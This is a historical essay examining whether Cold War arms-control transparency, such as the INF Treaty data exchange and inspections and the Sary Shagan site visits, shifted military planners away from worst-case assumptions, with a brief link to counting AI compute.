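# Whether arms control transparency shifted military planners away from worst-case assumptions

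## What worst-case planning is and how to tell whether openness changed it

Worst-case planning means sizing military forces against the strongest threat that planners cannot rule out, instead of the most likely one. Arms control transparency means showing a rival one's forces and activities by agreement, so that its planners can rule out more threats. From 1986 on, the Soviet Union, the United States and their allies told each other how many missiles, tanks and aircraft they had, let foreign officials check, announced exercises in advance and later allowed flights over their territory. Supporters of these agreements expected, among other benefits, that defence ministries would stop preparing for forces that did not exist.

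It is hard to tell whether openness led the ministries to stop assuming the worst, because the disclosures coincided with deep cuts in weapons and the end of the Cold War. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, since governments that suspect each other's AI programs may end up counting compute (the processing capacity used to train or run models, often measured in operations, or FLOP) much as missile planners once counted launchers.

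### Why planners assume the worst

A rival's intentions can change overnight, but its capabilities take years to build and leave traces such as factories, railway spurs and crews in training. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded that a state must therefore plan against what a rival could do, as Nelson reports in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018). Nelson adds a distinction from decision theory between risk, where the odds of each outcome are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A planner who knew the odds could weigh each possible threat by its probability and buy forces accordingly. Without the odds, people fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming the worst scenario consistent with what they know. (Nelson has treaty negotiators in mind, but force planners depend on the same intelligence.) If this is right, supplying the missing information should make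 planners less likely to assume the worst. John Mearsheimer, whom Nelson also discusses, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that uncertainty about a rival's intentions makes its capabilities threatening, whatever those capabilities are. On his view, an exact count of a rival's tanks would leave its neighbours nearly as worried as before.

Worst-case planners limit themselves to plausible threats. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said in his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, intelligence analysts also hedged toward the worst case, because they thought that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate only wasted money. Disclosure can influence worst-case planning by making some threats hard to believe, even though it cannot make a rival friendly.

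Two states that both plan for the worst case can frighten each other even if neither wants a war, as missile defence in the 1960s shows. By late 1966 the Soviet Union had begun to build interceptors around Moscow and a second system, Tallinn. US analysts disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to shoot down bombers, missiles or both. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara admitted that the final scale of the Soviet effort was a matter of conjecture. He wrote that the United States must still plan on the major Soviet cities having some missile defence by the early 1970s, and his remedies included a new submarine missile and a version of the land-based Minuteman missile with three separately aimed warheads. He also argued against a heavy American defence of cities, because Moscow would answer it with more missiles. He understood that one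 side's defences could prompt the other to add missiles, but his own remedies were part of the same cycle. Soviet planners who watched American warheads multiply could hardly know that the extra ones were insurance against defences that Moscow might never build.

During a 1972 exercise, the Kremlin's leaders heard a briefing on a hypothetical US attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity, as Burr and Savranskaya recount in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The 1995 contractor study they published, which drew on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that US analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike.

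The loop is not inevitable, however. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) denied that the United States had regularly overestimated Soviet forces. He also denied that an overestimate must produce an overreaction, since a government that expects a larger threat may still decide that matching it is not worth sacrificing other goals. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* supports his first claim, because American forecasts during the 1960s tended to underestimate Soviet missile forces. Yet McNamara was planning against a worst case in those same years, so his worst-case assumptions must have come from somewhere other than the forecasts.

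### Estimate, scenario and force decision

A worst-case assumption can appear in an intelligence estimate, a planning scenario, or a force or budget decision. An estimate is an intelligence service's judgement of what a rival has or can do, and analysts often give it as a range. A planning scenario is the attack or other contingency that a defence ministry tells its forces to prepare for. It includes an assumption about warning time, the days between detecting a rival's preparations for war and its attack. A force or budget decision settles what the ministry buys, where it bases its forces and how many of them it keeps on alert.

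Getting from one level to another takes further assumptions. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that in the early 1950s NATO credited the Soviet Union with 175 combat divisions and concluded that it needed 92 of its own. It set the lower number because it believed its own divisions were larger and stronger. An official can also hold different views at different levels without being inconsistent. An example is the US Army intelligence chief's footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a National Intelligence Estimate (the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies) that the State Department later published. In August 1960 he believed that at the start of that year the Soviets could have launched only a few intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in an emergency, probably from test facilities. For planning purposes,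 however, he thought it "prudent to assume" that they had already had an operational force.

The same separation explains McNamara's position in 1966. Soviet missile deployment had exceeded the previous year's estimate. The forecast for SS-11 missiles in mid-1968, for example, had risen from 200–250 to 320–400. But deployment had not exceeded the "higher than expected" case on which McNamara had based the US program, so the low estimate had not left US forces too small.

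### The missile gap

The clearest early example of new information contradicting a worst-case assumption is the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. The table shows how US intelligence forecasts of Soviet launcher numbers fell.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
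| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, three rival forecasts | | | 200, 400 or 700 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |

Analysts produced the early figures without counting launchers. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), another estimate in the State Department's published series, explains that its figures were based partly on how many missiles Soviet planners would need for various purposes. A force of 400–500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would have given Moscow a very high assurance of severely damaging US bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The disagreement over Soviet capabilities was largely about Soviet intentions. The majority thought the Soviets would not pay for a crash program of that size, so they settled on a lower figure.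 The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", so he projected a rise to 880 launchers by mid-1964.

By August 1960 the analysts had not identified an operational launching site away from the test ranges, or any troops training to operate one. The Army's intelligence chief took this as evidence of a small force and complained that his colleagues were ignoring it and producing "unrealistic over-estimation". The others took it as a gap in their intelligence. Both readings fitted the facts, which is why it is so hard to refute a worst case with an absence of evidence.

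Photographs mostly settled how many long-range missile launchers the Soviet Union had. CORONA, the first successful American reconnaissance satellite program, began operating in August 1960. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, satellites of this sort located launch complexes and showed the number and type of launchers. The June 1961 estimate was still 50–100 launchers. A memorandum in the State Department's documentary history reports that early that September, views within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125, and that the existing estimate was "probably too high". Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate to 10–25. Censors have cut the passages that name the source of the new evidence, but the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite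 photography.

Some worst-case assumptions remained. The analysts believed they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likeliest deployment areas, and the top of their range allowed for a few complexes they had missed. The Air Force had the same material but kept to its estimate of about 50 launchers. Not all of the news was reassuring, either. The analysts kept their estimate of 250–300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, and were now more confident in it.

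The United States obtained this information without Soviet disclosure. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), Moscow's propaganda had built up an image of great ICBM strength, and the Soviets did everything in their power to deny the Americans the data. The episode is therefore not direct evidence about transparency agreements, but it does show how much effect an accurate count can have, and at which level.

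The newer intelligence on Soviet missiles changed force decisions rather little. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, dated 23 September 1961, recommended a build-up to 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris submarine missiles by 1967. McNamara was still crediting the Soviets with 25–50 launchers. He planned for a well-executed Soviet attack, with limited warning, on US forces in their normal peacetime state, and no photograph of a launch site could have altered that scenario. In November Kennedy's advisers told him, in the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, that most of them thought the proposed forces larger than military needs could justify, particularly given the newer intelligence. They also asked whether the build-up might provoke a Soviet one. By September 1967 the United States had the 1,000 Minuteman and 656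 Polaris launchers that McNamara had recommended.

McNamara cited diminishing returns, not the lower estimate, when he rejected a larger build-up. The Air Force and Navy had asked for a total of 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, and he offered them 1,887. He said the services' forces would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy few additional targets. He argued that his plan would hold up even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast, about 850 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964, came true. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a briefing his staff gave him that January, a Pentagon study had already concluded that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force against threats far larger than any in the intelligence estimates. A ministry that buys forces to withstand the whole range of an estimate has little reason to buy fewer when the range narrows.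 There was also political pressure against buying fewer. Kennedy's advisers expected that persuading the public to accept a slower build-up would take a major effort, and two years later Gordon, in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, was still weighing whether Congress would accept a budget with no further strategic build-up.

### What the agreed measures add to satellites

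By the time governments began to exchange information, each superpower could already observe the other with its own satellites and other sensors, without the other's cooperation. Arms control treaties call these national technical means. President Johnson said of the satellites in 1967, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has," according to a document from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs them. The early satellites recorded on film, and days or weeks could pass before anyone looked at a picture, so they were suited to counting bombers, missiles and submarines but not to detecting preparations for an attack, according to The Space Review. Satellite cameras also cannot photograph what is inside a building.

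A transparency measure is an agreed practice by which a state shows others its forces or activities. The simplest kind is a data exchange, a formal declaration of the numbers, types and locations of forces, which the parties update at set times. It can cover things that are hard to observe by satellite, such as missiles in storage or which unit a tank belongs to. It also commits the state to a list of what it has, so a photograph of an undeclared missile becomes evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

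On-site inspection is a visit by another state's officials to check a declaration or an activity on the ground. Inspectors can enter a shed and count what is in it, measure a missile, and compare what they find with the declared figure for that place and day. Their evidence about sites they do not visit is indirect. It rests on the risk a state takes with every false entry when it cannot predict where inspectors will go next.

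Overflights put an aircraft with agreed sensors above another state's territory. The pictures may add little for a superpower with good satellites, but they may be the only ones that a state without satellites has of its own. A government can also show them to allies or to the accused party without exposing a secret source.

States use exercise notifications to tell each other when, where and on what scale troops will gather. These notifications are the standard example of a confidence-building measure, a step that makes military activity more predictable without limiting weapons. They affect warning time. If states announce their large exercises, an unannounced concentration of troops stands out as a possible preparation for war, whereas without announcements it might be just another exercise. Notifications contain almost no information about how many tanks a state owns. Those numbers fell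 under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped five kinds of weapon, called treaty-limited equipment: tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters.

### The test

To say that one of these measures changed worst-case planning, one has to answer four questions about it:

1. What did planners assume before the disclosure, in the estimate, the scenario or the force decision?
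2. What did the other side actually disclose?
3. What did planners assume afterwards?
4. Do force cuts, political change or satellites explain the shift better?

The hardest part is telling whether openness caused a change in planners' assumptions. When a treaty eliminates a class of missile, the worst case shrinks because the missiles are gone, whether or not anyone declared how many there were. When a hostile government falls, planners may drop a scenario even though the number of tanks has not changed. Where satellites had already supplied a figure, a declaration can at most confirm it. Timing helps to separate these causes, since data cannot explain a change that came before the first data exchange. Papers that planners wrote at the time also help, and they are more reliable than what planners recalled after the Cold War had ended well.

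The fourth question is unusually easy to answer for the missile gap. In September 1961 the Soviet Union was adding missiles, and relations were so bad over Berlin that the United States had called up reserves, so neither force cuts nor political change can explain why the estimate collapsed. A transparency measure can be credited in the same way only if planners lowered an assumption after a declaration, a visit, a flight or a notice, and had not already lowered it because of their own satellite evidence.

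## The 1987 missile treaty and the dispute over how many SS-20s existed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 suits this test well because US intelligence agencies still disagreed about the number of Soviet SS-20 missiles when Moscow declared its total. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventionally armed.

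The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1977. The missile could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres, and its launcher was mobile, so crews could hide it under any large roof. In response, NATO began stationing American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe in late 1983.

### What each side had to show the other

The two governments attached a site-by-site list of their missiles to the treaty. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) gives the number of missiles and launchers at each base, depot, factory and test range on 1 November 1987, along with map coordinates and the dimensions of each type. The Soviet Union listed 1,836 missiles at 128 sites and the United States 859 at 30, according to a Congressional Quarterly summary among the press clippings in the CIA's declassified file *DDCI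 Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

Moscow was slow to hand over the figures. They came in four instalments, the last on 2 December, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988). A Soviet general at first refused even to supply a photograph of the SS-20, saying the Americans would never see one outside its canister. Moscow sent a picture on the morning of the signing.

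Inspectors then checked the list in stages. For the baseline inspections, teams of ten had 60 days from 1 July 1988 to visit the listed sites and compare what they found with the declared numbers, according to Joseph Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). At elimination inspections they watched the other side burn, blow up or crush its missiles, although each side could also destroy up to 100 by launching them. Once a site had got rid of its missiles and the buildings that went with them, a close-out inspection confirmed it.

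Short-notice inspections continued for 13 years to check that no missiles had come back. The treaty allowed 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. A team flew to an agreed entry point and only then named the site it wanted to see, and the hosts had nine hours to take the team there. Inspectors could look into any structure or container big enough to hold a missile, a launcher or a single missile stage. Soviet negotiators had originally wanted inspectors only to count what their hosts showed them. On the night of 6 December, two days before the signing ceremony, the two delegations were still arguing about buildings large enough for a stage but too small for a whole SS-20.

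The Votkinsk missile plant, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. In October 1987 the Soviets disclosed that the first stages of the two missiles looked so alike that an inspector could not easily tell them apart. The Soviets could therefore have hidden production of banned SS-20s behind permitted SS-25 production. To guard against this, the treaty set up permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Up to 30 American inspectors could live there, scan every missile canister that left the plant and open eight canisters a year to measure the stages inside. Soviet inspectors received matching rights at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. The Soviets also had to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles out for American satellites to photograph, up to six times a year for the first three years.

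Even the sensors at the factory gate required some mutual transparency. The Soviets had to be able to read everything the American equipment sent home, or they might suspect it of spying, and the Americans had to know that nobody had forged the data in transit. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories proposed sending the data unencrypted with a short code attached, computed from the whole message with a secret key. Anyone could read the message, but nobody without the key could alter it and still produce the right code. The Americans would later hand over the old keys so the Soviets could check that the codes had hidden nothing.

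### The sites that stayed closed

Inspectors could not enter a site that was not on the list. This was partly an American choice. The Reagan administration had at first wanted short-notice inspections "anytime, anywhere", until American intelligence experts, military officials and weapons developers pointed out that Soviet officers would gain the same right in the United States. The demand weakened further in July 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to abolish the missiles altogether, since officials thought a ban easier to verify than a limit. (A single SS-20 in the open would then be a violation, whereas under a limit someone would have to show that it was one too many.)

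The idea returned briefly in November as the "Froot Loops plan". Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff told the Soviets that they could see a factory making Froot Loops breakfast cereal if they asked. But each country would keep a secret list of sensitive places that it could refuse to open. The American negotiators had doubts about the lists because Moscow might put too many sites on its own. The chief Soviet negotiator dismissed the plan, and the two sides settled for inspections of declared sites only.

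NATO governments were just as protective of their own property. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* that Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium would admit Soviet inspectors only to the American facilities on their bases. Jesse Helms, the Republican senator from North Carolina who led the opposition to the treaty, wanted stricter verification. Senator Alan Cranston replied that Helms's system would give the Soviets unrestricted access to the nuclear reactors in Helms's own state.

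### Deployed missiles and stored missiles

Before the declaration, US officials estimated that the Soviet Union had 441 deployed SS-20s. They could be fairly confident of this number because deployed missiles sat at permanent bases with distinctive garages, one launcher to a garage, which officials could count by satellite. Spare missiles were harder to count because they had no launchers of their own and could sit in a depot for years.

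The memorandum does not list a total for the SS-20, but its count of second stages implies there were 650, because the SS-20 was the only Soviet intermediate-range missile with two stages. The Soviets declared 470 deployed intermediate-range missiles, of which 65 were old SS-4s and the other 405 were SS-20s. The remaining 245 SS-20s were not deployed. Most of these were in storage, including 144 at a single depot in Belarus, and 36 were still being manufactured at Votkinsk.

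| Count of SS-20s | At operating bases | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US figure before the declaration | 441 | | |
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | | | 550–600 |
| Soviet declaration, November 1987 | 405 | 245 | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, revised | | | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, early 1988 | | | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, early 1988 | 800–900, with reloads | 200–300 | 1,000–1,200 |
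| Destroyed by May 1991 | | | 654 |

The agency estimates come from the New York City Tribune, a conservative newspaper that relied on unnamed sources and whose articles are in the CIA file. The Los Angeles Times, in *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*, also reported from its own sources that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated about 1,000 missiles, while the CIA's figure was closer to 650. The disagreement between the agencies is therefore better supported than the exact numbers.

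The two governments nearly agreed on the number of deployed missiles, with the American figure 36 higher than the Soviet one. The Tribune attributed the difference to 36 SS-20s that US analysts had lost sight of between 1984 and 1987, as SS-25s replaced SS-20s at two bases. It also reported a suspicion that the 36 missiles were still at the bases, hidden in the longer SS-25 garages, where opening the roofs could expose them.

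Nearly all of the disagreement concerned missiles that satellites could not see. Subtracting the 441 deployed missiles from each total leaves roughly 110 to 160 spares in the CIA and State Department estimates and roughly 560 to 760 in the DIA's, compared with the 245 that the Soviets declared.

The DIA seems to have reached its figure mostly by multiplication. The Pentagon had long held that each SS-20 launcher had at least one reload missile. With 441 launchers, that made at least 882 missiles, not counting those kept for training, testing and replacing damaged missiles. Another calculation, based on five missiles per launcher, gave about 2,250. Helms circulated this higher figure to his colleagues, and he conceded in his memorandum that it was derived rather than detected, which could also be said of the forecasts behind the missile gap.

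The assumption about reloads had some basis, however. The Soviets did turn out to have many spares, about three for every five deployed missiles, and the CIA and the State Department had underestimated them. Shortly before the signing, US intelligence expected the treaty to cover at least 2,000 Soviet warheads in all, but the Soviets told the negotiators that they would eliminate more than 2,900. American officials guessed that the difference came from extra reloads and spares and from obsolete missiles that the Soviets had retired but never scrapped.

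### How the agencies treated the Soviet number

The CIA and the State Department raised their estimates after the Soviet declaration. The Tribune reported that the Soviet figure had embarrassed them, and that their new estimate of 700 implied they believed Moscow was being substantially honest. That belief is somewhat reasonable, because a government that wants to hide missiles has little reason to declare more than the two agencies had suspected. But Moscow did not know the classified estimates, and a government hiding missiles might declare some of its spares to make a false total more believable.

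The DIA did not lower its estimate of 1,000 to 1,200 missiles. According to the Tribune, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff met the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, in late January 1988 and pressed him to reduce it. One source claimed that Perroots's superiors had warned him that he might jeopardize ratification. He reportedly refused, saying that no new intelligence cast doubt on the estimate. The account of this pressure rests on one newspaper's anonymous officials. In his reported reply, Perroots was treating the Soviet declaration as an adversary's claim, which no inspector had yet tested. He saw the declared total of 650 as no reason to doubt his own estimate, whereas Helms saw it as evidence of cheating.

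That same week, Helms asked Reagan to halt consideration of the treaty until the agencies had settled the dispute. He charged that the Soviets were concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s. He also feared that officials would tone down the DIA's figure before senators could use it. Nothing in the Tribune's account of the January meeting suggests that this fear was unfounded.

The administration's main answer did not depend on the count. Paul Nitze, the veteran arms negotiator, had admitted in December that the treaty could not rule out a hidden missile. He argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so the missiles would not amount to a militarily significant force. Edward Rowny, another presidential adviser, told senators that the Soviets could not rely on hidden missiles for more than a few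 years without flight tests. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's defence secretary until November, said he did not know whether the Soviets had 200 extra missiles, but endorsed the treaty.

This approach tolerated the worst case, much as McNamara had done with the Air Force's forecast in 1961. But hidden SS-20s might not decay enough in the first year or two to make a difference in a crisis, and the Tribune reported that, according to most internal assessments, the United States had very little chance of finding mobile missiles that the Soviets wanted to hide. The Senate nonetheless approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, before the first baseline inspection.

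### Did the higher estimate go away?

It is still unclear whether or when the DIA withdrew its figure. The figure of 950 in the draft National Intelligence Estimate was open to revision in January 1988, so it may never have become the agreed view. The CIA has declassified a file titled *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), but censors withheld at least ten pages, and the released pages contain no production figure.

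The eliminations could not settle how many SS-20s existed, because inspectors saw only the destruction of missiles that the Soviets had declared. The Soviets destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, with inspectors from both countries present. That total is very close to the 650 originally declared, and the difference of four need not indicate deception, since the negotiators had planned to update the data after the treaty took effect. But if the Soviets had hidden another 300 missiles, the tally would still have come to about 650.

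The baseline inspections were a more demanding check. If every launcher had a reload missile nearby, the Soviets would have had to remove hundreds of missiles from the operating bases before the Americans arrived in the summer of 1988. They had more than six months, so this was possible, but they would have had to keep the missiles somewhere else afterward. Each later short-notice visit would have left fewer places to hide them, though only among the listed sites.

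The best evidence against a large hidden SS-20 force came from the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 rather than from the treaty. Thirty of the 48 declared SS-20 bases and both main depots had been in Belarus and Ukraine, whose newly independent governments had little reason to keep a hidden force secret for Moscow. No hidden stock of SS-20s has come to light. By 1991, however, hardly anyone in Washington was still planning against the SS-20, because the declared missiles had been scrapped.

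The treaty is therefore much weaker evidence for the benefits of transparency than one might expect. The only revised estimate that newspapers reported after the declaration was higher than before. The high estimate probably fell out of use eventually, but inspections, the destruction of the missiles and the collapse of the Soviet state are all plausible causes, and the published record does not separate them. The declaration did at least turn a vague argument about reload rates into a claim about particular buildings that someone could inspect.

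### General Rogers and the limits of counting

Bernard Rogers, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe until June 1987, objected to the treaty because he worried about NATO losing its own missiles, above all the Pershing II. An exact count of SS-20s could not have settled that objection. The CIA put his article on the subject in the file it prepared for its director ahead of a Senate hearing.

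NATO planned to answer a Soviet invasion with conventional forces and, if those were failing, to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Rogers thought the conventional forces could fight for less than two weeks, because they were short of ammunition and of the trained soldiers and spare equipment needed to replace their losses. To make the nuclear threat believable, NATO needed land-based weapons that were certain to reach important targets inside the Soviet Union, and the Pershing II could do so within about 13 minutes. He argued that submarine missiles were no substitute, because the Soviets could not tell a limited strike from the start of an all-out one.

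Rogers also denied that the SS-20 had created the need for the American missiles. Britain was retiring its Vulcan bombers and Soviet air defences were improving, so he thought NATO would have had to deploy new missiles even if the SS-20 had never existed. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, however, called the SS-20 the main impetus for NATO's decision. The agency's view implies that reassuring disclosures about SS-20s should have reduced NATO's need for missiles, whereas Rogers's view implies that the number of SS-20s hardly mattered.

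Even eliminating every SS-20 would not have removed the threat to Western Europe. Rogers calculated that the Soviets were giving up only about 3 percent of their nuclear warheads and that almost all the rest could still strike Western Europe. A planner who stopped worrying about the SS-20 could apply the same worst-case assumptions to the SS-25.

Nitze replied that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, some of which could reach deep into the Soviet Union. Rogers answered that most of the remaining systems had very short ranges, down to nine miles for artillery shells. His successor, John Galvin, told senators that he could still carry out his mission under the treaty. The CIA's prepared response was that European officials across the political spectrum supported the treaty, and that rejecting it would do more harm to the alliance than ratifying it.

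All of these arguments depended on what Soviet leaders would believe about NATO, not on how many missiles the Soviets had. Rogers even counted Soviet uncertainty as an asset, because Moscow might doubt that NATO would use nuclear weapons first but could never rule it out. To the extent that NATO relied on Moscow fearing the worst, it had a reason to be wary of some kinds of openness.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

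The first serious doubts about the Soviet declaration involved a smaller missile, the SS-23. When the treaty was signed, the Los Angeles Times's *The Washington Summit* included a table listing 20 Soviet SS-23s. The totals in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* imply 200, some at Soviet bases in East Germany. The newspaper may have been counting launchers, which would account for much of the gap. The Soviets again seemed to have revealed more than the public knew.

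In early 1990, after the fall of the communist government, East Germany disclosed that its own army had SS-23s. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some, and the three countries held about 70 in total. None of these missiles had been in the declaration.

Moscow argued that the missiles were no longer Soviet because it had transferred them before signing the treaty. This was legally arguable, since the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Americans had themselves insisted that it did not cover West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles. But the Pershings were well known, and the Soviets had spent months demanding that their warheads be destroyed while keeping quiet about similar arrangements with their own allies. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith.

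The episode harmed trust by showing that a list could be accurate for everything it covered and still leave out missiles that NATO would have faced in a war, because they belonged to Soviet allies. It did not show that any entry in the Soviet list was false, nor did it vindicate the DIA's estimate for the SS-20. American inspectors had no right to look for the missiles at the allies' bases, and the information came out because governments fell. The military consequences were slight, since the Warsaw Pact was also falling apart.

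### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The right to inspect ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. After 2001, the United States had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to check Russian compliance.

In 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had disguised the work. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden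 range.

Inspectors might not have caught this even if they had stayed. The permanent team at Votkinsk was watching a ballistic missile factory, and the short-notice visits had excluded missile production plants. But when inspections ended, each side lost a routine way to raise a suspicion and have the other answer it on the spot.

Russia denied the charge and said the missile could fly no farther than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the launcher and the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. The United States dismissed the display because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister, and it did not change its assessment. The baseline inspections of 1988 had followed agreed definitions, measurements and rights of access, whereas Russia alone chose what to show at this event. Washington announced its withdrawal in February, Russia suspended its own participation,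 and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

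## Visits to secret research sites: the Sary Shagan laser and biological laboratories

Research sites are harder to inspect than the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, which inspectors could count and measure, because a rival worries mostly about what the scientists there will build next. In the late 1980s the Soviet government nevertheless let Americans into a few of its most secret sites, hoping to disprove claims about weapons that it denied having. The best documented visit was to a laser at Sary Shagan, a missile defence test range in Kazakhstan. The visitors seem to have been right about the laser they saw, but the Pentagon did not change its estimate.

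The dispute over the laser grew out of missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep these defences small in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research program on defences that might include lasers in space. His officials argued that the Soviets were already doing the same work.

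### What the Pentagon published and what the agencies thought

From 1981 the Department of Defense made its case in *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet that it updated most years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger launched the 1985 edition at a news conference broadcast to Brussels, Bonn and Tokyo, and called its material on Soviet lasers the most important part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seeking ‘Star Wars’ Monopoly, Weinberger Says*. The administration wanted $3.7 billion for SDI the following year. *Soviet Military Power* stated that the Soviets already had ground-based lasers that could interfere with US satellites, and that over 10,000 Soviet scientists and engineers worked on lasers. A pencil sketch showed a domed building at Sary Shagan firing a white beam into the sky.

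The intelligence agencies were more careful in their secret joint assessment that December, the Director of Central Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1985), which the government declassified with many cuts in 2021. They thought that two facilities at Sary Shagan had lasers with the potential to attack satellites. The first might structurally damage an unprotected satellite at a maximum altitude of between 100 and 400 kilometres, depending on assumptions about the equipment, and harm delicate components much higher up. The second might structurally damage a satellite passing overhead at 200 to 300 kilometres in clear weather. The Director also warned that the technology had peaceful uses and military uses other than as a weapon, such as laser radar, which locates an object by bouncing light off it. The document also included the figure of about 10,000 scientists, but this was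 estimated from published literature and covered all laser research, only some of which could apply to weapons.

After the 1989 visit, two of the visitors wrote that the CIA's assessment had apparently agreed with their own findings, and that the Pentagon had chosen to publish only the worst case. The declassified estimate supports the second claim better than the first. Its uncensored paragraphs record no CIA dissent about Sary Shagan, although the CIA's analysts thought their colleagues too pessimistic about Soviet lasers in space. The State Department's analysts added that the agencies' predictions of when space lasers would be tested had for years been much too early. The worst case about Sary Shagan was therefore a view that the agencies held with many conditions, most of which did not reach the public.

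### The argument in Moscow

The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to show the Americans that the claim was false. In *Reference note*, a memorandum of 7 February 1987, he insisted that the complex only tracked satellites and that its power was thousands of times too low to destroy one. He thought the claim was doing damage, because the British foreign secretary had said that it finally persuaded him to support British participation in SDI. Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev invite five to eight American scientists and journalists at short notice, so that they would have little time to prepare. The trip would take four hours.

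Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was undecided about allowing a visit. He saw the case for it but expected the Pentagon to cite the size of the buildings as proof of future plans. The commander of the air defence forces opposed a visit because the Americans might guess what the Soviets intended to build next.

Staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee set out the fullest objection in an undated *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. The site had two laser installations, both built with parts from the early 1970s. One, LE-1, located objects in space with a battery of ruby lasers that looked like a museum piece. The other, Terra-3K, used a laser of about 5 kilowatts, but any specialist would recognize it as a mock-up for aiming a weapon. The staff expected visitors to conclude that the Soviets were either extremely backward or insincere.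 Visitors would ask why they were being shown obsolete equipment and what stood at the other sites on the range, where there was a sample laser weapon for air defence. The staff also could not see why Moscow should prove that it had no way to counter SDI. Like General Rogers, they saw some value in keeping an adversary uncertain.

The Central Committee rejected the proposal on 12 February, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). The staff's note put the laser's power at a few kilowatts and contradicted Velikhov's claim that the laser had nothing to do with weapons. The note is useful for judging the later visit because the staff wrote it in secret for their own superiors and had no reason to understate the laser's power.

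### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Velikhov had more success that September, when he showed a group an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The visitors included members of Congress, journalists and Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. American satellites had found the radar in 1983. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outward, but this one was about 1,000 miles inside the Soviet Union and looked across Soviet territory. The Pentagon feared that it would help direct interceptor missiles as part of a nationwide defence.

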